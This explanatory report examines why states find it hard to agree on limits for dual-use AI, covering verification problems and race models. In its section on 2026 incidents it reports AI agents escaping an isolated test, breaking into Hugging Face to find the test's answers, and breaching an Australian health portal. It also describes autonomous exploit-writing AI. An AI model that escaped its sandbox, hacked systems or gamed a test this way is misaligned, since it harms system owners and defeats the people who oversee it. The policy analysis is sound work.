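# Why states struggle to agree on limits for dual-use AI: race dynamics, competitiveness arguments and the record of international institutions

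## Dual-use AI and what it would mean to limit it

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) applications. Nuclear technology is the usual example, since enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched much further, be used in bombs. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use, because the chips, models and engineers behind a customer-service assistant can also serve an army or a criminal. A limit is a rule that forbids, caps or sets conditions on the development or use of some capability. States have negotiated limits on nuclear technology since the 1940s, but by early December 2026 they had agreed on very few for AI.

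Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains such a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. When training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Both training and running take compute, meaning processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. This year's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one, so a rule written for frontier models will go out of date unless it is updated.

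### The same skill for defenders and attackers

Security researchers and attackers both look for flaws in software, the researchers so that somebody can repair them and the attackers to break in. Their work is much the same until they decide what to do with the flaws they find.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, is built for this work. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI officials said that the model had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser and had developed exploits (working attacks) for 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. The software's owners received reports of all these flaws and patched them. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, described the Linux work differently, as a search that found 948 "potential issues"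 and prepared patches for them. The two accounts do not quite match, since a potential issue is less than a flaw with a working attack, but they show that journalists could report the same work as either attack or repair.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI said it had trained an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse fewer "higher-risk, dual-use cyber tasks". It offers its specialised models only through Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security work, and gives other defenders general models through a second tier, Daybreak Blue. The safeguard therefore depends partly on checking who the customer is, and that check can be weak. Max Justicz, a hobbyist whom Fernholz interviewed, said he had joined the Blue tier by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He then used a model to examine some code he knew and within two hours found a severe flaw in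 Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it.

On 17 November Google described a system it calls exploit_agent, which its researchers had found on a server left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the software compared programs before and after a security fix to work out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack, and launched it at websites that had not yet updated. Google's researchers said they had not previously seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in "without a human in the loop". Some of the language models it used ran on the operator's own computers, so no AI company could cut off access to them.

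There is some early evidence on whether defenders or attackers gain more from such models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. By this measure, attackers did no less damage, though they also gained nothing visible from the extra disclosures. Restricting the model to a few American firms also left software security unequal between countries. This makes international agreement harder, because a limit that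 one government considers a precaution can look to another like an attempt to withhold an advantage.

### Who would have to agree

The United States and China lead in AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said, in remarks reported by VOA, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

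Only a few companies train frontier models. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests such models for dangerous abilities, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of AI systems in use inside companies. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a government that monitors only products on the market will miss some of the strongest systems.

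The chip supply chain is even narrower. Nvidia, an American firm, designs many of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A government with authority over one of these firms can affect AI development far outside its borders.

Most states have no such control. They buy or rent AI services, or host data centres full of other people's chips. Australia, Finland and Norway train no frontier models, yet their hospitals, banks and ministries are exposed to what the models can do. These states can regulate what enters their own markets and try to persuade the states that do have control.

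### What a limit could apply to

A rule can take hold at any of several points between the factory and the user.

The earliest is the chip. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The United States imposed this limit on other states unilaterally. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the strains on US-China relations.

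At the next stage, training, a rule could cap the compute used in a single run or forbid a developer to start one before certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs in the summer of 2026 after the security incident it describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This was the company's own decision, and it could reverse it at any time.

Limits could also apply at a third point, the model's weights. After the same incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. A law could require developers to secure weights in this way, or forbid them to publish the weights of models above some level of ability. Such a ban would have to take effect before publication, because a developer cannot recall the copies afterward.

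A limit on release restricts who may have a model but leaves the developer free to build it. In September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It demands mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

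Finally, a rule can apply to particular uses. In June 2026, India's central bank published draft guidance for the banks and other firms it regulates. These firms would classify their models by factors including how autonomously they act, and would ensure that people can override, suspend or switch off a model. As Hindustan Times describes it, the draft does not restrict what anyone may build.

A rule on chips is comparatively easy to enforce because chips are physical objects from few suppliers, but it restricts hospitals as well as missile laboratories. A rule on uses can target only the harmful ones, but it is harder to enforce because it has to cover everyone who holds a copy of the model.

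### What form an agreement could take

Agreements differ in how firmly they bind states as well as in what they cover. A binding treaty creates obligations in international law and can set up a body to inspect the parties, but it is also the hardest kind of agreement to secure. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

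A voluntary pledge is a political commitment that its makers can legally abandon. The Finnish-Norwegian declaration is one such pledge, although it calls for a legal ban. Companies also make voluntary pledges.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or a notification, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capability. One example is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to establish in September 2026. Such measures are easier to agree on than limits because both rivals can keep building as fast as they can, but they also achieve less for the same reason.

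A small group of states can also make an agreement in any of these forms. So few countries make advanced chips or host frontier companies that a handful of governments could agree on a rule with worldwide effect, but other countries would have no say in it.

### Why the demand for limits grew in 2026

Much of the pressure came from a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out multi-step computer tasks on their own, entered real systems without authorisation.

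The largest incident took place in July. OpenAI was giving its agents a cybersecurity test that it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a Reuters count cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. It later called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

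On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and outside researchers published their own, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents had been evading their restrictions for about two months. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. The public record for most of those two months therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own account.

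In the second case, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal held aggregated figures, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The delay in reporting the breach angered the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company sent notice on 10 September to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*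 (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then made it public.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It also emerged at the hearing that agents had reached data in at least five Australian government websites and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email.

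Anthropic also disclosed four incidents between July and September, and METR's May assessment had documented 44 cases in which agents from across the major developers acted against their users' intentions.

It is debatable how far these incidents support international limits. They were accidents during training and testing, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and no government was behind them. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Cyprus Mail that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Enforcement would address some of the harm, but it would do little about breaches known only to the company, and reporting in the United States was still voluntary, as the congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express. It also wouldn't settle what happens when an accident reaches a rival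 country. In a passage that The Straits Times quotes, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argued that if agents had entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could have assured the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Four obstacles make it hard to turn such worries into an agreement between states. First, outsiders struggle to tell military uses of AI from civilian ones (distinguishability), and because both sectors rely on the same systems, inspecting one would reveal a good deal about the other (integration). Second, each state has reasons to race for the lead, even where it would rather that everyone slowed down. Third, limits may slow economic growth, or governments may believe that they do. Fourth, a state that accepts a limit will want to check that its rivals are keeping to it, which is hard when it may have to look for a file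 on a server.

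## Why civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

States have agreed to arms control treaties even though nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone does not prevent agreement. Shipyards build freighters as well as battleships, and a rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead. In *Dual Use Deception*, published in *International Organization*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. They therefore ask how dual-use technologies differ from one another, and identify two variables, distinguishability and integration.

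Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability, the ease of telling military uses from civilian ones, by four attributes. The first is physical difference. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, but many dangerous microbes also have peaceful uses and look the same in either case. The second is the development pathway, or whether the military version needs its own equipment and production methods. The third is deployment, since armies may keep their version in different places or operate it differently. The fourth is how quickly a state can turn a civilian product into a weapon. If this takes years, its rivals have time to notice.

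Integration is how far a technology has spread through a state's armed forces and its civilian economy. It tends to be higher for technologies that have more uses and cost less. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery everywhere, for example, but civilians use it for little besides setting off avalanches safely.

### Catching a cheat without giving away secrets

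Both variables matter because a state checking on a rival needs enough information to detect cheating, but the inspections that supply this information may also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Low distinguishability makes detection harder. If a bomb factory looks like a fertiliser plant in satellite pictures, inspectors have to go inside to find out which it is. High integration makes disclosure more harmful. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a ban on armed drones, with inspectors visiting civilian factories to check that nobody is arming the drones. The inspectors could also learn how the firm builds its power systems, which its competitors would like to know, and how many drones the country could produce in a war. The inspectors' government could use what they learned to choose targets for bombing or sabotage. Inspections could do this damage even to a state that complies with the ban,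 so refusing to admit inspectors doesn't prove that a state is cheating.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example of how narrow a disagreement over verification can be. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

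### Four combinations

Each variable can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect of each combination, along with one of their cases.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Modest prospects: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects: naval vessels | Worst prospects, the "dead zone": anti-satellite weapons |

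Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. Over the next few years the Soviets moved their missiles into underground silos, while their space rockets grew larger and still took off from well-known open pads. American intelligence could now distinguish the two from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in the 1970s the two governments agreed on missile limits.

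Space technology, by contrast, became harder to classify as civilian or military. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and analysts could usually work out which. By the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

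Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can serve either purpose. But nuclear technology has few uses, and states keep it separate from their other technology. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many states have tolerated intrusive inspections.

Warships, by contrast, belong to a technology with many uses, and a foreign inspector in a shipyard could learn about much of the fleet. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem by having no inspections. Intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction and estimate its size without entering the shipyard.

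### How good the evidence is

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as platforms for weapons, in the modern era. They compiled the list from existing lists and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Because some technologies changed over time, they split the 24 into 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study that scored both variables, recorded whether states had reached an agreement and how they monitored it, and looked for signs that negotiators had worried about detection or disclosure. They graded 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

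That tally probably overstates the support for the theory. The same researchers scored the causes, recorded the outcomes and graded the fit, and some of the grades look generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone because no agreement limits them, but the results don't list any proposals for one either, so perhaps nobody wanted one. The dead zone also contains only five episodes, and in one of them, biological weapons since 1953, states did sign a treaty, although it had no means of verification.

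Comparisons between technologies at the same moment are more convincing. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a second agreement on long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. The governments and their mutual distrust were the same in both negotiations, so something about the weapons must explain at least part of the difference.

According to the online appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's article, military drones were easy to recognise until 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. States had agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of drones above a certain range and payload. After 2006, cheap civilian models multiplied and states agreed on no new limits, and by 2012 the 1987 controls covered only 7 percent of drone systems. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that governments have more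 to lose by restricting a product once many firms sell it, whether or not inspectors can tell military versions from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome, and they leave politics and the balance of power to other research.

### Where AI falls, layer by layer

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military systems will probably resemble civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in their code, and that states will refuse to reveal that code because AI will be part of so much else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) more bluntly calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable" and says it is structurally impossible to restrict only the military kind.

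Neither verdict is based on a test. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, but they left components and enabling technologies out of their dataset, so they are extending their theory to something it was not built on. In the appendix, they give quick scores to some of the technologies they excluded. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and AI would presumably score the same. But they warn against counting such cases as evidence, because states had little to gain by limiting these technologies.

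AI also has several layers, which differ from one another. Vaynman and Volpe score only hardware separately, and only briefly, so the placement that follows is an inference from their four attributes.

**Chips and data centres** are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what they are used for. A large cluster draws a lot of power and needs cooling and networking, as Daley notes. A satellite can photograph the building but can't show whether a bank or an air force is using the chips inside. Being able to find data centres is still useful for enforcing a cap on everybody's computing power regardless of purpose, because inspectors would have to count chips or operations but not find out who uses them.

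Training runs are also hard to classify as civilian or military. Daley considers a frontier-scale run a "reasonably visible industrial event", but often there is no military purpose to detect yet, because the developer trains a general model and customers, including armies, decide later how to use it. Unusual training data, such as sonar recordings, would be a clue, but only to someone with access to the data. Adapting a trained model to a military task also usually takes far less compute than training it, so the distinctly military work could fall below any compute threshold designed for frontier models.

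**Model weights** are the hardest layer to separate into civilian and military. The same file can answer customers' questions and help plan an air raid, and converting it takes about as long as copying it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count". Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* quotes the researcher Haruki Ueno's warning that software can also leak or be stolen through the internet. Disclosing weights to inspectors is unusually dangerous because an inspector who copies them has the model, whereas one who sees a missile would still have to build it.

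**Finished applications**, such as targeting systems, are the easiest to distinguish. A targeting system takes data from military sensors, sends its results to weapons and is deployed with military units, so an intelligence service may recognise it without reading any code. *The Tragedy of Productivity* dismisses this difference because it considers civilian and military AI the same technology in different "deployment contexts". But deployment is one of Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes, and moving missiles into silos did much to make them distinguishable.

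Even so, recognising a military drone doesn't reveal whether its software chooses targets or waits for a human decision, and an update could quickly change this. *AI Verification*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes inspections to establish whether a system contains AI and whether that AI could control functions that an agreement regulates. Inspectors would have to examine the software inside a weapon, which few armies would allow. A ban on a whole class of recognisable systems therefore looks easier to verify than a rule about how their software behaves.

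Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use technologies in the dead zone, rather than whether they possess them. Other states can often see the effects of an attack without inspections, but only after the damage is done. Cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe also place in the dead zone, are a discouraging precedent. Their appendix mentions a narrow 2015 agreement between the United States and China to reduce industrial espionage, and norms on state-sponsored attacks that all UN members accepted in 2021. The UN norms are nonbinding and include no means of verification.

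### A data centre with two kinds of customer

A commercial data centre that also serves a defence ministry is a hard test for any agreement. In a hypothetical case that builds on one from Daley, two rival states agree to declare every training run above a certain amount of compute and to let a joint body check that they do. One of them has a large cluster where an AI company trains models, retailers run their websites and the defence ministry analyses intelligence.

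The inspectors want to know whether anyone has carried out a large undeclared run. The company can open its own records, but a hidden run could have used the ministry's share of the chips, so the inspectors need to account for that share too. Daley lists what they might ask for: chip inventories, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, network traffic, and details of the workload. From these the inspectors could work out how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how the company organises its most valuable process. Complying would reveal all this even if the ministry had never trained a model, so the ministry would have good reason to refuse. So far this is what Vaynman and Volpe would expect.

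Verification becomes easier if the agreement covers only the total amount of computation, because inspectors no longer need to distinguish military from civilian uses. Disclosure still matters, which makes data centres more like warships than anti-satellite weapons. States did manage to limit warships, because a battleship's size was visible from outside. Outside measurements of computation are much less reliable. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work, and that inspectors need more access to tighten it, which means more disclosure.

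The ministry could also move out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that monitoring exposes less. Integration therefore depends partly on where governments choose to put their facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters, with rules to protect trade secrets. It notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared losing their trade secrets.

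A separate building for the ministry, however, would be the obvious place for a forbidden run and the place where inspectors are least welcome. Either the agreement would have to cover the building after all, or the rival would have to trust its own spies to notice what goes on there. The ministry would also lose the shared capacity that presumably led it to rent space.

### Could better tools change the answer?

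The best argument against the verdict that AI falls in the dead zone is that technologies can become easier or harder to distinguish over time, as Vaynman and Volpe's own cases show. Missiles became easier to distinguish within a decade, while satellites and drones became harder. The Soviets put their missiles in silos to protect them, which also made verification easier. Engineers might deliberately make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI.

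*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one possible way to tell civilian and military AI apart. Devices fitted to AI chips might detect and block certain uses, such as training on dangerous biological data outside controlled facilities. More speculatively, a chip might lock itself if someone used it to operate a military drone. Owners could then show that their chips were doing civilian work, which would raise distinguishability. If the device reported only whether the chip had complied, inspectors would learn little else, so inspection would be less dangerous even though AI remained just as integrated. That would bring AI closer to nuclear technology, where states have accepted intrusive checks.

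For this to work, the devices would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and has time to take them apart. They, or some other method, would also have to account for every important cluster, including secret ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tool for gathering raw evidence of how a cluster uses its compute, but does not cover undeclared compute.

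The forbidden use would also need to leave a recognisable trace in the computation. Dangerous biological data might leave one, but translating intercepted messages or planning supply convoys looks much like office work. The paper on hardware guarantees accepts that some high-risk military uses may not be tied to any easily detected facility, which is one reason it considers monitoring civilian chips.

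Finally, the reports would have to stay harmless when a rival puts them together. Daley warns that a long series of narrow reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it has better AI to analyse them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already criticised research on new technology and verification for focusing almost entirely on the gains in transparency. Daley expects the fear of such leaks to create a cycle in which a worried state hands over less data, its rival grows more suspicious and asks for more access, and the first state worries more. He points to recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would hold across a whole agreement against a determined state, a possibility he calls conjecture.

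## What race models say about agreement

Better inspection tools are useful only to states that want an agreement. One way to work out when states would want one is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller lists each side's options, assigns a payoff to every combination, and looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. There is no world government to enforce a pact on AI, so a pact is likely to last only if keeping it is an equilibrium. Inspections and penalties may help make it one.

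A race model can show what the US and Chinese governments would have to believe for restraint to last. The modeller chooses the payoffs, so the model can't establish whether the two countries are racing or how dangerous the technology is.

### Three descriptions of a race

In the simplest games, two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain their AI development or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher is better.

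| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

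A stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The race becomes a stag hunt if the payoffs change so that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side and racing alone is worth only 3.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on trust. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, then on average restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is above one half.

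A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones, which is probably the case for AI that finds software flaws. Suppose two states both have stag hunt payoffs, but each has watched the other build up its cyber defences and concluded that the other wants to dominate. The next table shows the game as either state sees it, with its own true payoff first and the payoff it wrongly attributes to its rival second.

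| Security dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state believes its rival will race whatever it does, so it races too, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right. Both end up with a payoff of 2, although they would have kept an agreement worth 4 to each if they had known each other's real preferences. Better information could help these two states cooperate, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma someone would have to change the payoffs.

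### Which game describes AI

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It scores each economy's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". States in this model care about relative gains, so a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure. Both therefore cut safety to the minimum. This gloomy result arises largely because the security score has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides, so nothing in the model offsets the advantage of speed.

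In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if racing to superintelligence is likely to end in disaster for the racer as well, each state would rather cooperate as long as the other does. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon worked out which condition separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets an outcome worth A, and the other gets one worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If only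 one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a country that stays cautious alone has a 25 percent chance of winning, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. Caution can then last only if both countries put the shared loss, c, above 2.

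Accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is, because in the model the full cost applies as soon as one country speeds up. A country that holds back alone therefore gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more danger than one, which seems likely. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) built a series of such games and found that adding cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

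### When cheating comes to light late

States deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states play the first game above round after round. Both promise restraint, and each threatens to race forever if it discovers that the other has cheated, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. Suppose also that a state discovers cheating only after k rounds.

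Whether the threat works depends on how much the states care about the future. A discount factor, δ, measures this: if δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now. A state that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round. A state that cheats gets 4 for k rounds and then 2 forever, which has the same value as a steady payoff of 4(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ, or 4 − 2δᵏ. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if

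3 ≥ 4 − 2δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

If the other side detects cheating after one round, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter it. If detection takes four rounds, the factor must be about 0.84, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94. Slow detection gives a cheater more rounds at the higher payoff and delays the punishment, which then counts for less. If a round is a month, a lag of several rounds is realistic, given how long companies can keep a model in-house.

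The contest may also end before a cheater is punished. Abraham and colleagues point out that the usual theory of repeated games assumes that play continues, but the first AGI can arrive only once. A chance that the game stops makes players give future rounds less weight, as impatience does. With a discount factor of 0.95, restraint can survive a detection lag of up to 13 rounds. If each round also carries a 10 percent chance that the contest ends, the effective factor falls to 0.855 and the longest tolerable lag to four rounds. This calculation still overstates the tolerable lag because it ignores the possibility that cheating helps the cheater win.

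In a repeated version of the model, AGI arrives at random, and countries gain smaller benefits from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. When the benefit of coming first outweighs the shared danger, countries can sustain caution most easily while AGI seems unlikely in any given round and careful development brings large benefits. An agreement to develop AI carefully would therefore weaken as both sides came to think AGI was close.

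Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied detection lags in a more detailed model. In the model, two companies continuously choose how fast to advance their AI, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as the gap widens. The companies can race, or they can pace their progress to keep the leading AI level with safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

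When the danger is low, the companies can't sustain mutual pacing. When it is high, mutual pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing by both is not. In between, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down does slightly better by racing too. It gets 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing.

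Fudenberg and Koh then assume that companies deploy new capabilities after a fixed lag and can hide them until then. A company that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing in return. The length of the lag affects the outcome only when danger is moderate, where pacing survives up to some maximum lag. When danger is low, even very quick detection can't sustain pacing. When danger is high, pacing can last however long the lag is, because neither company wants to run ahead of safety knowledge anyway.

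Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), concerns trust in a rival's judgement. In its model, each company decides when to stop for good, and stopping removes any further risk. Even if both are rational and see at once when the other stops, they may go further than a monopolist would. At worst they go as far as a company that keeps wrongly expecting its rival to stop at any moment. Doubts about the rival's rationality add another danger, but if trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

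### How much safety a leader can afford

Real developers can also cut some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

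A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI works. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing a level just below 0.3. Winning would give it an average payoff of about 0.3, while letting the leader win would give it 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the other team has to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then give it just under 0.2, while letting the leader win would give it 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

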